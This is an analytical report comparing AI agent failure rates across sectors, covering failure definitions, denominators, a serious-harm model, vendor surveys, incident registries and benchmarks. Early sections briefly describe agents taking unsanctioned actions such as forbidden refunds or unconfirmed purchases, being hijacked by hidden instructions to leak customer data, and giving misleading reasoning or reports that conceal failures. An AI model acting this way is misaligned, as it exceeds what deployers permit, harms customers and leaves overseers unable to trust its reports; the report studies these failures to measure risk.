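# Why AI agents fail more often in some sectors than in others

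## Agent failures, failure rates and four differences between sectors

An AI agent is a language-model system that uses tools to take actions, such as running code, changing records or sending messages. An airline's agent, for example, can look up a booking, cancel it and refund the customer, whereas a chatbot can only explain the refund policy. The deployer is the organisation that uses the agent in its own systems or offers it to customers. The developer, which built the underlying model, is often a different company.

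Software firms, hospitals, banks, utilities and public agencies all now deploy agents, and the failure rates they report differ widely. Some of the difference comes from the agents and the settings they work in, and some comes from who counted the failures and what they counted.

### Task failures, unsanctioned actions and compromise

The airline agent commits a task failure when it does the work badly but stays within its permissions, for example by refunding 180 euros for a flight the passenger asked it to cancel when the fare rules give 210. It takes an unsanctioned action when it does something on its own that its deployer did not permit or would have forbidden, such as refunding a non-refundable ticket when the airline has forbidden such refunds. It is compromised when an outsider steers it, for example by hiding instructions in a message that lead it to forward the passenger's details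 to them, or when an outsider steals its login and uses its access directly.

People draw the line between a task failure and an unsanctioned action in different places. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, partly on simulated airline customer service where agents issue refunds and change bookings. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model, but the researchers counted them together with unauthorised changes and skipped identity checks, so their tally mixes task failures with unsanctioned actions. They also cite a real incident that is more clearly an unsanctioned action, in which OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the required user confirmation.

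Observers can see an unsanctioned action, and misalignment is one possible explanation for it. A misaligned agent pursues something other than what its developer or deployer intends, with no attacker involved. An agent may also break a rule because it misread the rule, and a misaligned agent may go months without breaking any. The agent's own account doesn't settle why it acted as it did. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites studies in which agents gave reasoning that did not match what drove their actions, or wrote reports that concealed failures.

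Attacks by people who run their own agents are different from failures of agents that organizations deploy. When a criminal uses an agent to break into a bank, that agent is working as its operator wants, and no agent that the bank deployed has failed. A list that mixes the two will make heavily attacked sectors look bad at deploying agents.

### Why a failure rate needs a denominator

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by a stated measure of use. The choice of measure can determine which sector has the highest rate. The figures below are invented and assume 100 organisations in each sector over one year.

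| Sector | Agents | Actions | Failures | Failures per organisation | Failures per agent | Failures per million actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 10,000 | 100 million | 1,000 | **10** | 0.1 | 10 |
| Hospitals | 500 | 5 million | 200 | 2 | **0.4** | 40 |
| Banks | 2,000 | 2 million | 400 | 4 | 0.2 | **200** |

Software has the highest failure rate per organisation, hospitals have the highest per agent and banks have the highest per action. All three rankings are valid. A chief executive can use the rate per organisation to judge whether to expect trouble this year, while comparing the quality of the agents requires the rate per action, for actions of similar difficulty.

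Surveys tend to record only whether an organisation has had at least one failure. The share of organisations with a failure rises with use, even when the agents are identical. If each action fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one failure in *n* actions is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With one failure per 100,000 actions, an organisation that runs 10,000 actions a year has about a 10% chance of seeing a failure that year. An organisation that runs a million is almost certain to see one.

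Failure rates in older industries are also hard to compare because their denominators differ. Amalberti, Auroy and colleagues (2005), in *Five System Barriers to Achieving Ultrasafe Health Care*, note that civil aviation counts accidents per million departures, military aviation per flight hour and road safety per mile, and that an unwary reader may conclude that driving is safer than flying. One scholar of "high reliability organisations" proposed to identify them by asking how many times they could have failed catastrophically and did not. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, objected that one can imagine a failure in every second of the day, so nearly every organisation would qualify. They would instead compare accident rates for a particular activity over a common period. Similarly, an agent vendor that divides failures by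 tool calls can report a lower failure rate than a rival that divides by finished tasks, even if its agent is no more reliable.

The numerator has problems too. The main one is the detection effect, in which better monitoring raises the number of reported failures even when the agents have not changed.

### A model of serious harm

Even a well-made failure rate says little about damage, since most failures are cheap. A simple product connects the two:

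**expected serious harms per year = A × p × u × s**

*A* is the number of consequential actions agents take in a year, meaning actions that change something outside the agent, such as a payment, a patient record or a live database. *p* is the chance that such an action is wrong or hijacked, which includes task failures, unsanctioned actions and compromise. *u* is the chance that no person or system stops or reverses a bad action in time, and *s* is the chance that a bad action does serious harm if it isn't stopped or reversed in time.

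The chances can be multiplied because each is conditional on the one before it. The actions need not be independent of each other. If one stolen password lets an attacker steer every copy of an agent at once, bad actions come in a cluster. The yearly average is still correct, but almost no actual year is close to it, because many years have few bad actions and then one has a great many.

Sector-wide averages are more misleading. A hospital agent might make most of its errors in appointment letters and very few in drug orders. Multiplying the average *p* by the average *s* would then overstate the danger, and it would understate it if the errors were mainly in drug orders. Calculating the product separately for each class of action and adding up the results avoids this problem.

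Rabanser and colleagues split risk in a similar way. They compute an agent's safety score as one minus the product of a violation's probability and its expected severity, a formulation they take from Kaplan and Garrick's 1981 work on risk. They keep that score out of their overall reliability average, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and catastrophically the rest would look fine in an average. The model above differs in giving the chance of a late rescue its own term, *u*. That term matters for comparing sectors because published figures cover different parts of the chain. A laboratory test of agents on set tasks estimates *p*. A company's incident log is probably closer to *A* × *p* × *u*, since few people report an error that a reviewer has already corrected.

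### What counts as serious harm

The natural starting point is the "serious incident" in Article 3(49) of the EU's AI Act. It is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
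- serious harm to property or the environment

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives "indirectly" and "irreversible" fairly broad meanings. Harm counts as indirect when, for example, a system misreads a scan and a physician who relies on it treats the patient wrongly. A disruption can count as irreversible when it destroys essential records that cannot be reliably restored, such as patient data, civil registries or financial transactions. So whether an agent that wipes a hospital's records causes a serious incident can depend on whether the hospital has usable backups.

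A slightly different list works better for comparing sectors: death or serious injury, lasting disruption of an essential service, or very large loss of property, money or data. It includes money and data because most agents handle them. It leaves out breaches of fundamental rights, which often build up over thousands of decisions with no single event to count, as when a credit-scoring system marks down certain neighbourhoods. The Commission's draft would itself restrict this category to large-scale interference. The list also requires a greater loss of property than the draft, which asks for damage that makes the property unusable for its purpose and mentions a minimum of 5% of the purchase price. A lot of broken office equipment would meet that test. "Very large" has no agreed threshold, so borderline cases need to be argued individually.

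The list also does not exclude hijacked agents. The draft limits causation to a system's intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, so whether it covers an agent under an outsider's control could be disputed.

Official reports under the Act won't support a comparison between sectors for some time. The reporting duty falls on providers of "high-risk" systems, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) keeps the definition of a serious incident but postpones the core high-risk rules to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Even then, the reports will understate failures in hospitals, because where an AI system is a medical device or a safety component of one, the Act requires its provider to report only fundamental-rights breaches through this channel.

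### Four differences between sectors

**Data sensitivity** is how much damage follows if someone exposes or alters the data an agent can reach. It mainly affects *s*. Mistakenly exporting a file of psychiatric notes does far more harm than exporting a file of restaurant bookings. Sensitive data can also raise *p*, because attackers have more to gain from hijacking an agent with access to it. But a deployer that knows its data is sensitive may give agents less access, which lowers *A* and counteracts both effects. The sector with the most sensitive data could therefore have the most harmful failures while reporting few of them.

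**Legacy integration** means connecting an agent to old systems that were not designed for software agents. It may increase failures through *p*, because undocumented fields and odd formats give the agent more chances to misunderstand what it is doing, but the evidence for this is limited. When Rabanser and colleagues renamed parameters and changed data formats in the tools that agents used, most models coped well, and rewording the instructions caused more trouble. Their changes were moderate, though, and cover only some of what a deployed agent meets. An increase through *u* seems at least as plausible, since an old system may lack an undo function, a test copy or any way to give an agent narrow permissions. Old systems can also offer some protection. A payment system that processes its files overnight gives staff several hours to catch a mistake, and a system that no one can connect to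 an agent keeps *A* at zero.

**Regulatory pressure** is the sum of the rules, inspections, reporting duties and penalties that apply to a deployer. It lowers *A* where it keeps agents away from certain work, and *u* where it requires human review or an independent check of the agent's work. It can also raise or lower the number of failures that become public. A duty to report reveals more of them, but Amalberti and colleagues describe how reports of adverse events fell after Florida opened hospitals' quality data to the public. Low figures from a heavily scrutinised sector are therefore not reliable evidence of good performance.

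**Tolerance for autonomy** is how much a deployer lets an agent do before a person must approve. More tolerance means a larger *A*, because the agent waits for approval less often, and a larger *u*, because people check less of its work. Rabanser and colleagues observe that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant when a person reviews its work, but an unacceptable autonomous system. They credit this human review with the wide adoption of coding assistants that are not very reliable.

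How much the backstop helps is disputed. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who approve one agent request after another stop paying attention to what they approve ("approval fatigue"), and that long use of automation weakens the skills reviewers need. If so, *u* gradually rises in an organisation even when its written policy never changes, and two sectors with the same approval rule can have very different values of *u*. The effect is plausible, but its size in a bank or a clinic is unknown, because a fair amount of the evidence in their position paper comes from programmers' accounts of their own work and from older research on automation. Some of the remedies they list, such as automated checks before approval and audits afterwards, don't rely on a tired reviewer's judgement at the time of approval.

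### Two older accounts of why industries differ in safety

People asked why some industries have more accidents than others long before AI agents existed. Two of the answers are directly relevant to *u* and to tolerance for autonomy.

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory of normal accidents after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and published it as a book, *Normal Accidents*, in 1984. In the 1999 edition, he attributes the danger to two properties of a system. One is interactive complexity, which means that parts affect each other in ways that nobody designed and that operators cannot make out at the time. The other is tight coupling, which means that processes run fast, in a fixed order, by a single method, with little slack. In one of Perrow's cases, a tanker on the Mississippi grazed a sunken wreck. Oil seeped into the pump room, then past a shaft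 seal into the hot engine room, where it turned to gas and exploded. The crew turned water hoses on the fire, which spread the oil. None of these steps was remarkable on its own. Perrow called such accidents normal because he thought them unavoidable wherever complexity and tight coupling occur together, though he also thought them rare.

In the model, complexity and tight coupling both raise *u*. Complexity keeps people from understanding what is going wrong, and tight coupling leaves them too little time to act. Tight coupling also raises *s*, because failures spread. Both properties can vary between sectors, and sometimes between organisations in the same sector. For example, in its 2019 summary of *Normal Accidents*, the US health research agency AHRQ considers many health care organisations complex but only hospitals tightly coupled.

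Perrow's critics accept his diagnosis more readily than his view that accidents are inevitable. Dulac and colleagues argue that he considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy, which does add complexity. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, for example, a piece of metal that engineers had installed for extra safety broke loose and blocked the coolant. But designers can also simplify a system or separate its parts. Dulac and colleagues think air traffic control is safe because its designers split the sky into sectors with few, carefully controlled handovers. In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) likewise recommends modular designs that stop failures from spreading, and he blames Chernobyl, Bhopal and Fukushima on bad management. This last point narrows his theory considerably. If most of the famous disasters were preventable, a sector's structure is a better guide to how far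 a failure can spread than to whether one will begin.

Amalberti and colleagues start from the workers. They ranked activities by the rate of catastrophe per exposure. Climbers who have scaled more than three of the 8,000-metre Himalayan peaks face a risk of death above 1 in 30; surgery runs at nearly 1 in 10,000, and anaesthesia for otherwise healthy patients at close to 1 in a million, about the level of civil aviation. The safety tools are much the same across industries, the authors say. What differs is how much freedom an industry will give up. To become "ultrasafe", it has to pass five barriers:

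1. It accepts limits on maximum performance, even for experts.
2. Professionals give up much of their autonomy to the team.
3. They stop being craftsmen and become "equivalent actors", as interchangeable as airline pilots are to passengers.
4. Senior leaders arbitrate between safety measures, so that staff do not protect themselves at their colleagues' expense.
5. The industry prunes rules that have piled up without making anyone safer.

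So in this account, safety requires limits on discretion, and those limits mean that some flights leave late or not at all. The fifth barrier comes closest to Perrow's worry about safeguards. European aviation regulators were adding more than 200 policies and rules a year while the accident rate stayed flat, and pilots broke more rules in response.

The ranking is weaker evidence than it looks. The paper identifies barriers by checking which traits go with which level of safety, and this method shows only association. The paper also acknowledges that some of the risk in medicine comes from the patient's condition. A surgeon who repairs a child's malformed heart has a harder job than an anaesthetist with a healthy adult, however much discretion each has. The same doubt applies to any comparison of agents in which the sector that allows more autonomy also assigns harder work.

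Agents are an odd fit for the third barrier. Copies of one agent should be ideal equivalent actors, but when Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times under the same conditions, agents that could solve a task often failed to do so consistently. The copies do share weaknesses, so an attack that works on one deployer's agent may well work on another deployer's copy.

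## What surveys and incident lists say about each sector

Companies that sell products for AI agents have paid for surveys of how often agents fail, and researchers have compiled lists of publicly known incidents. The surveys rank the sectors, but most of the differences between sectors are small enough to be due to chance, and the incident lists can't be used to rank sectors.

### Sinch's survey of withdrawn agents

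The largest survey is Sinch's *The AI Production Paradox* (2026), which covers agents that communicate with customers by text, email, chat or phone. Sinch sells the messaging and voice services that such agents run on. According to Sinch's *About “The AI Production Paradox” research* (2026), the respondents were 2,527 directors, vice presidents and top executives from an outside panel, surveyed in January 2026. They worked in ten countries, all at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. Sinch excluded organisations with no plans to use AI in customer communications.

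Of these organisations, 62% had a live agent, and 74% of that group said yes when Sinch asked whether an agent had "ever been rolled back or shut down due to a governance failure". The question has no time limit, so early adopters have had more time for this to happen. A single case is enough for a yes, however many agents the firm runs.

In Sinch's *Production is where the real story starts* (2026), about 31% of firms with a live agent had rolled one back because it leaked personal data, 21% because of false statements or a risk to the brand, 17% because nobody could audit what it had done, and 6% for some other governance reason. These are shares of all firms with a live agent, including those that never had a rollback, although Sinch sometimes describes them as shares of rollbacks. Together they come to about 75%, so leaks account for a little over 40% of rollbacks.

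The causes cover very different events. A leak could be a task failure, an unsanctioned action or the work of an attacker. A rollback for lack of an audit trail may not involve any error by the agent. A bank that withdraws an agent because it cannot reconstruct the agent's decisions may have prevented a harm, yet it looks worse in this survey than a bank that leaves the same agent running. A rollback is partly a sign that someone noticed a problem and acted, which would lower *u* in the model of serious harm.

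The rates for individual industries come from the same chapter and from three Sinch articles: *Investing in AI governance isn’t keeping financial services agents live*, *Healthcare must overcome more than compliance to scale AI communications* and *Retail AI is scaling on a foundation*. The table includes estimates of how many people each rate is based on. The estimates for technology and professional services assume that the overall share with a live agent, 62%, applies to those sectors.

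| Sector | Respondents (approx.) | With a live agent (approx.) | Had rolled one back | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 420 | 260 | 66% | ±5.8 points |
| Financial services | 515 | 315 | 69% | ±5.1 |
| Retail | 410 | 260 | 71% | ±5.5 |
| Healthcare | 470 | 260 | 75% | ±5.3 |
| Professional services | 275 | 170 | 85% | ±5.4 |

Telecommunications, the sixth industry, must be at roughly 80% for the overall average to come out at 74%.

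### How much of the ranking is chance

The last column shows sampling error, or how much a percentage would vary if the survey drew different respondents. For a share *p* among *n* respondents, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 400 respondents, the margin for a figure of 69% is about ±4.5 points. Only firms with a live agent could have rolled one back, so the finance figure is based on fewer respondents and its real margin is a little wider.

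The margin of error on the gap between two sectors is even wider. Healthcare is 6 points above finance, with a margin of about 7, so the two could easily have the same true rate. Professional services is 10 points above healthcare and 19 above technology, with margins of 7 or 8, so its high ranking is probably real. The order of technology, finance and retail could change in a repeat survey.

These margins also assume a random sample, but the survey used a commercial panel. Some other differences in the data are as large as the gap between sectors. Rollback rates range from 63% in North America to 83% in the Asia-Pacific region, and reach 90% among French firms. A sector with many respondents in France or Australia would show a high rollback rate for that reason alone. Rates also differ by the respondent's job, with 77% of technical leaders reporting a rollback, against 69% of business leaders.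 Sinch describes the two groups as colleagues at the same organisations, but in its method note it refers only to individual respondents, so some of the gap may come from differences between their employers.

The ranking of sectors can also change with the denominator. Healthcare is the slowest of the six industries to deploy, with agents live at 55% of its organisations, compared with 61% in finance and 63% in retail. As a share of all surveyed organisations, withdrawals were lowest of the three in healthcare, where about 41% had withdrawn an agent, compared with about 42% in finance and 45% in retail.

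### The detection effect

Firms with better controls reported more rollbacks. Among organisations with what they called fully mature guardrails (limits and checks around an agent, such as a filter on what it may send), 81% had withdrawn an agent. Sinch thinks the most likely reason is that these firms monitor their agents better and see failures that others miss.

This is the detection effect. Suppose two firms each have three incidents in a year. The first firm catches each incident with probability 0.3 and the second with probability 0.7. A firm reports at least one incident unless it misses all three, so the chances are:

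- first firm: 1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%
- second firm: 1 − 0.3³ ≈ 97%

The second firm looks much worse in a survey, although its agents did just as badly. A survey can even rank the two firms in the wrong order. If the first firm had six incidents instead of three, its agents would be doing worse than the second firm's, but its probability of reporting at least one incident would be 88%, still lower than the second firm's.

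A modest improvement in monitoring could explain Sinch's result. If every firm had three incidents and withdrew an agent whenever it detected one of them, detecting 36% of incidents would produce the overall withdrawal rate of 74%, and detecting about 43% would produce the 81% rate.

Other explanations also fit. Sinch asked about current guardrails but about rollbacks at any time, so some firms may have built their guardrails because of a rollback. Firms with mature guardrails may also use agents more. In finance, Sinch found that organisations were twice as likely to be at the most advanced stage of deployment with each step up in guardrail maturity. The maturity ratings are also subjective. In healthcare, 36% of top executives rated their guardrails "fully mature", but only 18% of directors did.

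Better detection doesn't obviously explain the order of the sectors either. Sinch says finance invests heavily in governance, so if monitoring decided the ranking, finance should have one of the highest rates, but it has the second-lowest. Its agents may fail less often, or their work may be easier, and the survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

Sinch's own conclusion deserves some suspicion because it favors what the company sells. Sinch says that satisfaction with communications infrastructure predicts success with agents better than anything else it measured. Its evidence is a correlation of 0.52 between that satisfaction and a firm's confidence about deployment, the strongest among 4,656 pairs of variables. But confidence is a poor measure of success, because Sinch also found that it made little difference to rollbacks, and 75% of confident respondents with live agents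 had seen one. Sinch also has a commercial interest in its finding that 91% of firms with a rollback have looked at a new communications provider or are doing so. That share is only slightly above the 86% of all firms that had at least exploratory talks with one.

### Gravitee's survey of incidents

Gravitee, which sells software for managing agents and the interfaces through which programs exchange data, asked about security instead of withdrawals. According to CSO Online's *1.5 million AI agents are at risk of going rogue* (2026), 88% of respondents said their organisation had "experienced or suspected" a security or data privacy incident related to an AI agent in the past year. The figure therefore counts a vague suspicion of a leak the same as a confirmed breach. It apparently also combines successful attacks on agents with agents' own mistakes.

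Gravitee's *AI agents blamed for security incidents at 9 in 10 healthcare firms* (2026) gives figures by sector:

| Sector | Firms with a confirmed or suspected incident | Agents that nobody monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 92.7% | 42.4% |
| Financial services | 88.7% | 47.2% |
| Travel and transport | 87.3% | 46.0% |
| Telecommunications | over 80% | 49.0% |
| Manufacturing | over 80% | 50.1% |

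Sources differ on who answered Gravitee's survey. According to Gravitee's method note, the polling company Opinion Matters surveyed 750 senior technology staff in December 2025, 500 in the United States and 250 in Britain, all at firms with at least 250 employees. Gravitee's February announcement uses the same number for the overall 88%, but other accounts of its report mention about 900 executives and practitioners. The sector figures most likely come from the 750, since the March release prints most of them above that method note. However, the release gives only "more than 90%" for healthcare, and the exact 92.7% comes second-hand from Claw Times.

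The share of unmonitored agents also differs between sources. Gravitee reports 47% and CSO Online reports 53%. The two figures add up to 100%, so CSO Online probably printed the monitored share by mistake. The 47% also matches Gravitee's headline figure of 1.5 million agents at risk. Gravitee multiplied an average of 36.9 agents per firm by about 85,000 large firms in the two countries, which gives just over 3 million agents, and then took the unmonitored share.

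The method note omits the number of respondents in each sector. The 5.4-point gap between healthcare and transport would exceed sampling error only if each sector had at least about 235 respondents, which together would be nearly two thirds of the whole sample. That is unlikely, because the survey covered at least five sectors.

Even a real gap between sectors could come from the number of agents each firm runs. If every firm had 36.9 agents and incidents occurred independently, an 88% rate would mean that about 5.6% of agents had an incident in a year. At that rate, a firm with 36 agents would have an 87% chance of at least one incident, and a firm with 46 agents would have a 93% chance. Ten extra agents per firm would therefore put healthcare above transport even if the agents behaved the same way in both sectors.

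Healthcare has the most incidents and the smallest share of unmonitored agents, as we would expect if closer monitoring detects more incidents. But finance monitors slightly less than transport and reports slightly more incidents, which doesn't fit that explanation. Hospitals may also have started to watch their agents more closely after something went wrong. Three exact incident figures are too few to tell which explanation is right.

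Gravitee and Sinch both put healthcare above finance. Neither gap is convincing by itself, but together they make a small difference between the two sectors somewhat more believable.

Reported incident rates differ much more between surveys than between sectors. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit that promotes security standards, found in January 2026 that 65% of 418 respondents had experienced an agent incident in the past year. Token Security, which sells security for agents, paid for that survey and helped write the questions. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), commissioned by the agent-security company Zenity, the figure is nearly half. Gravitee's figure is 88%, about 40 points higher than that, while the sectors within its survey all fall between 80% and 93%.

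The surveys' wording probably explains part of this. No respondent in the Token Security survey reported an incident without material business impact, so respondents seem to have counted only harmful incidents. Gravitee invited its respondents to include suspected incidents. Organisations also can't report incidents involving agents they don't know about, and 82% of those in the Token Security survey had discovered previously unknown agents.

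### Lists of public incidents

Incident lists don't depend on a manager's memory, but they can include only events that become public. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six steps: someone must detect the harm, recognise that AI caused it, record it and report it, and then a database must pick up the report and judge it to be within scope. Small differences at each step multiply. If one sector's incidents pass each step with probability 0.9 and another's with probability 0.7, about 53% of the first sector's incidents reach the database and only 12% of the second's. According to the framework, incidents are more likely to get through if they occur in regulated sectors, are dramatic or have English-speaking victims.

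Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) published the most detailed list of agent incidents in *The Agent Incident Registry*. It has 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. They searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, press reports and court records, found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates. Each record had to have a retrievable source and a quotation from it that established the event. They left out deepfakes, jailbreaks that only produced text, and older kinds of software that decide eligibility. A second person checked every label but could see the first person's choices, so the check doesn't measure independent agreement.

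The registry separates realised harm, where a real person or organisation suffered a consequence, from a demonstration that harm was possible:

| How the event became public | Records | Realised harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 | 84% |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 | 95% |
| Vulnerability or threat reported through responsible disclosure | 199 | 2 | 1% |
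| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 | 3% |

Overall, 38% of records involve realised harm. That share depends almost entirely on the mix of record types. If security researchers published a hundred more demonstrations, it would fall sharply even though deployed agents would be no safer.

The same problem affects what looks like the registry's most striking result. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself took the action, the share with realised harm rises with autonomy:

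- assistants: 8%
- agents that need approval for consequential actions: 8%
- semi-autonomous agents: 24%
- fully autonomous agents: 54%

Autonomy may well increase harm, but this list is poor evidence that it does. Real attacks and failures without an attacker make up 8%, 8%, 31% and 56% of the records in the four groups, close to the shares of records that involve harm. Most records about assistants are vulnerabilities that researchers found before anyone got hurt. When Kumar and colleagues reweighted the full catalogue so that every group had the same mix of disclosure types, the shares involving harm became 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, with no clear trend. That adjustment is shaky, because the approval group has only one or two records in each of the categories where harm is common.

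Kumar and colleagues say that the registry cannot give failure rates. It has no count of the agents in use or the actions they took, and people seldom publish cases in which a safeguard worked. The number of records also depends on how much each source publishes. A single security-research site supplied 75 of the 336 records, none with realised harm, and removing it raises the overall share of records with realised harm from 24% to 31%. Removing the ten largest sources raises it to 40%. A malware campaign with thousands of victims counts as one record, as does a single deleted database.

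The registry also makes sectors hard to compare because it sorts incidents by the kind of system involved, such as a coding agent or a browser agent, rather than by the deployer's industry. Data on financial loss and on whether actions could be reversed were too sparse to analyse, so the list can't show which sector's failures were serious. The researchers disclose that their employer sells agent-security products, and a long public list of agent failures helps to sell them.

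For *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, a university team, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), compiled a larger list of 695 incidents from two public repositories, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository. The person was involved at every step in 65% of the incidents, and the agent acted largely on its own in 35%. Wang and colleagues are also careful not to treat these counts as a measure of risk, because the counts cover only reported incidents and the team's definition of an agent includes many chatbots. Treated as risk, the counts would imply that low autonomy is more dangerous, the opposite of what the registry's percentages suggest.

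Two checks in the study give some idea of how much the lists miss. One repository had 20 entries with "agent" in the title and the other had 16, but only six incidents appeared in both. The researchers also sampled 280 records that their search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the study. Applied to all 2,775 such records, that rate would add about 230 incidents to the 695. This estimate includes only failures that had already reached a public repository.

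Even more complete incident lists would need a measure of how much each sector uses agents. Microsoft estimates that software and technology companies run 16% of the world's active agents, manufacturing 13%, finance 11% and retail 9%. Dividing each sector's incidents by its share would be better than comparing raw counts, but it would give a rate per agent, not per action, and these four sectors account for only about half of all agents. Changes over time are also hard to interpret. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that public attention to AI increases reporting to the AI Incident Database, while incidents that have become routine may get less coverage. It finds that detection also affects the misuse figures that OpenAI and Anthropic publish.

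*Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) compares finance and healthcare by the share of turns with a defect, where a turn is one step of an exchange with an agent. The share was 41.6% in finance (2,083 of 5,002 turns) and 41.9% in healthcare (2,096 of 4,998). That difference is far smaller than its sampling error of about 2 points. The turns come from a validation set rather than live use, and the three main types of defect occur in nearly equal numbers (1,385, 1,381 and 1,314), so the similar rates may partly reflect the test's design.

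## The same agents tested on different sectors' work

Surveys can't separate how good an agent is from how hard its work is or how its deployer uses it. A benchmark can hold the agent constant, because it gives many agents the same tasks and scores the results. If the same agents fail equally often on hospital and bank tasks, harder work isn't why hospitals report more failures. The reason must be how hospitals deploy agents, which agents they buy or how they count failures. If the agents fail more often on hospital tasks, the work itself may explain part of the gap.

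The argument works only if the benchmark's tasks resemble the work that deployers in the sector give to agents. A hospital that uses agents only to book appointments won't see the failure rate that the same agents have on triage. The tasks for different sectors also have to be selected in a comparable way, since a benchmark's builders decide how hard to make it.

### Scores by industry

*SQBench* (Sun, 2026) tested 27 configurations, each a model with a particular reasoning setting, on 220 tasks in July 2026. Sixty of the tasks simulate business work in four industries, and every configuration did worse on these than on the rest. To pass, an agent had to meet all the functional requirements and trigger none of ten listed risks, such as inventing a source or exceeding its authority. The average pass rate was 13.8% in finance, 17.8% in the industrial sector, 20.7% in healthcare and 21.7% in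 public administration. Nearly all the failures were due to incomplete or incorrect work. Agents fully completed a business task 317 times, and only 17 of those attempts failed because they triggered a listed risk.

The 7.9-point gap between finance and public administration is only slightly larger than the difference one task can make. Each industry has 15 tasks, so one task that every configuration passes adds 6.7 points to its industry's average. If the pass rates of individual tasks have a standard deviation of 25 points, the margin of error on the gap between two industries is about 18 points. Sun warns that there are only five tasks for each combination of industry and type of work, so the results don't establish that one industry is harder than another. Each configuration also attempted each task only once, and without scores from human experts it is hard to tell difficult tasks from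 unclear ones.

*OCCUBENCH* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covered more industries by using a language model to simulate each workplace's systems. When an agent calls a tool, for example to list the patients in an emergency department, the simulator generates a plausible response and keeps track of any changes. Fifteen models attempted 382 tasks based on 100 job scenarios.

| Industry | Scenarios | Average completion | Lowest and highest model |
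|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 19 | 71% | 60–86% |
| Public service | 7 | 70% | 60–84% |
| Technology | 16 | 69% | 60–80% |
| Healthcare | 7 | 67% | 52–81% |
| Industrial | 12 | 65% | 51–85% |
| Science | 4 | 64% | 31–94% |
| Commerce | 9 | 63% | 50–81% |
| Agriculture | 7 | 62% | 35–84% |
| Education | 8 | 59% | 31–84% |
| Transport | 11 | 57% | 40–77% |

These averages cover all 15 models. The paper's own averages are slightly lower, such as 70.1% for business and 56.2% for transport, apparently because they leave out GPT-5.2, the best model.

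Hu and colleagues suggest that business and public-service tasks follow well-documented procedures, while transport tasks require an agent to balance many constraints at once. That is plausible, but their task selection probably hides some of the difference between industries. They discarded tasks that agents always or never solved, and for each remaining task they kept the version that agents failed most often. This makes the benchmark better at separating models, but it also removes the easiest tasks from industries where much of the work is easy.

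Hu and colleagues also found that different models did best in different sectors. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest score in education (84%) but scored 62% in healthcare, where Qwen 3.5 Plus reached 81%. Claude Opus 4.6 led in transport with 77% but scored 53% in commerce. They advise organisations to choose a model for their own industry, but the samples are small for that. The healthcare scores are consistent with 21 tasks, so Qwen's lead over Gemini there is only four tasks.

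Of the three industries that both benchmarks cover, industrial work is the hardest in each, followed by healthcare and then public administration. Two random orderings of three items would match one time in six, so this match is weak evidence. Finance may rank differently in the two. It is the hardest industry in SQBench, but OccuBench puts anti-money-laundering reviews and expense audits in business, its easiest category.

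Agents' Last Exam (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) has more realistic tasks, built from projects that professionals had already completed, often over days or weeks. It scores the agents' finished files mostly with automatic checks. In the October 2026 version, the best agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, fully solved 24% of the public tasks, and most agents solved none of the hardest ones. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are newer than any model in those results, so the scores probably understate what agents can do now.

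The sector breakdown gives partial credit and averages over several agent programs running Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.5. Computational mathematics and agriculture scored highest, at roughly 55–85%. Business and legal work scored about 50–55%, and education scored below 25%. Education is also near the bottom in OccuBench, but agriculture is third from the bottom there. Sun and colleagues left transport out of the breakdown because it had too few tasks. They examined the failures of Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7 and found that about three quarters came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. They interpret this as a lack of domain knowledge. Agents often improvised scripts instead of using the profession's own software.

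None of this explains the small gap between healthcare and finance in the surveys. If harder work caused more withdrawals and incidents, SQBench's scores would predict more of them in finance than in healthcare, but Sinch and Gravitee both found slightly fewer in finance.

### Differences between kinds of work

In SQBench, the type of work made more difference than the industry. Agents passed 10.7% of quantitative audits and 24.6% of compliance and risk-control tasks, and 25 of the 27 configurations did better on compliance. Each type has only 20 tasks, so this gap is also uncertain. Still, a bank and a hospital that both use agents for audits may have more similar failure rates than two departments of the same bank that use agents for different types of work.

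A larger test supports the same conclusion. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) tested 16 agents on 555 tasks that involve customer records, such as refunds, bookings and account changes. Its authors work at Salesforce, which sells customer-record software and agents to go with it. On average, the agents completed 56.35% of customer-support tasks, compared with 77.15% in travel, the next-hardest area, and 90.24% in onboarding. All 16 agents did worse on customer support than on the benchmark as a whole. The 21-point gap between support and travel is unlikely to be due to chance. With 125 support tasks and 93 travel tasks, the margin of error on that gap is about 12 points even in the worst case, where the agents either all pass a task or all fail it. However, all the records and customers are synthetic, and other support tasks might be easier.

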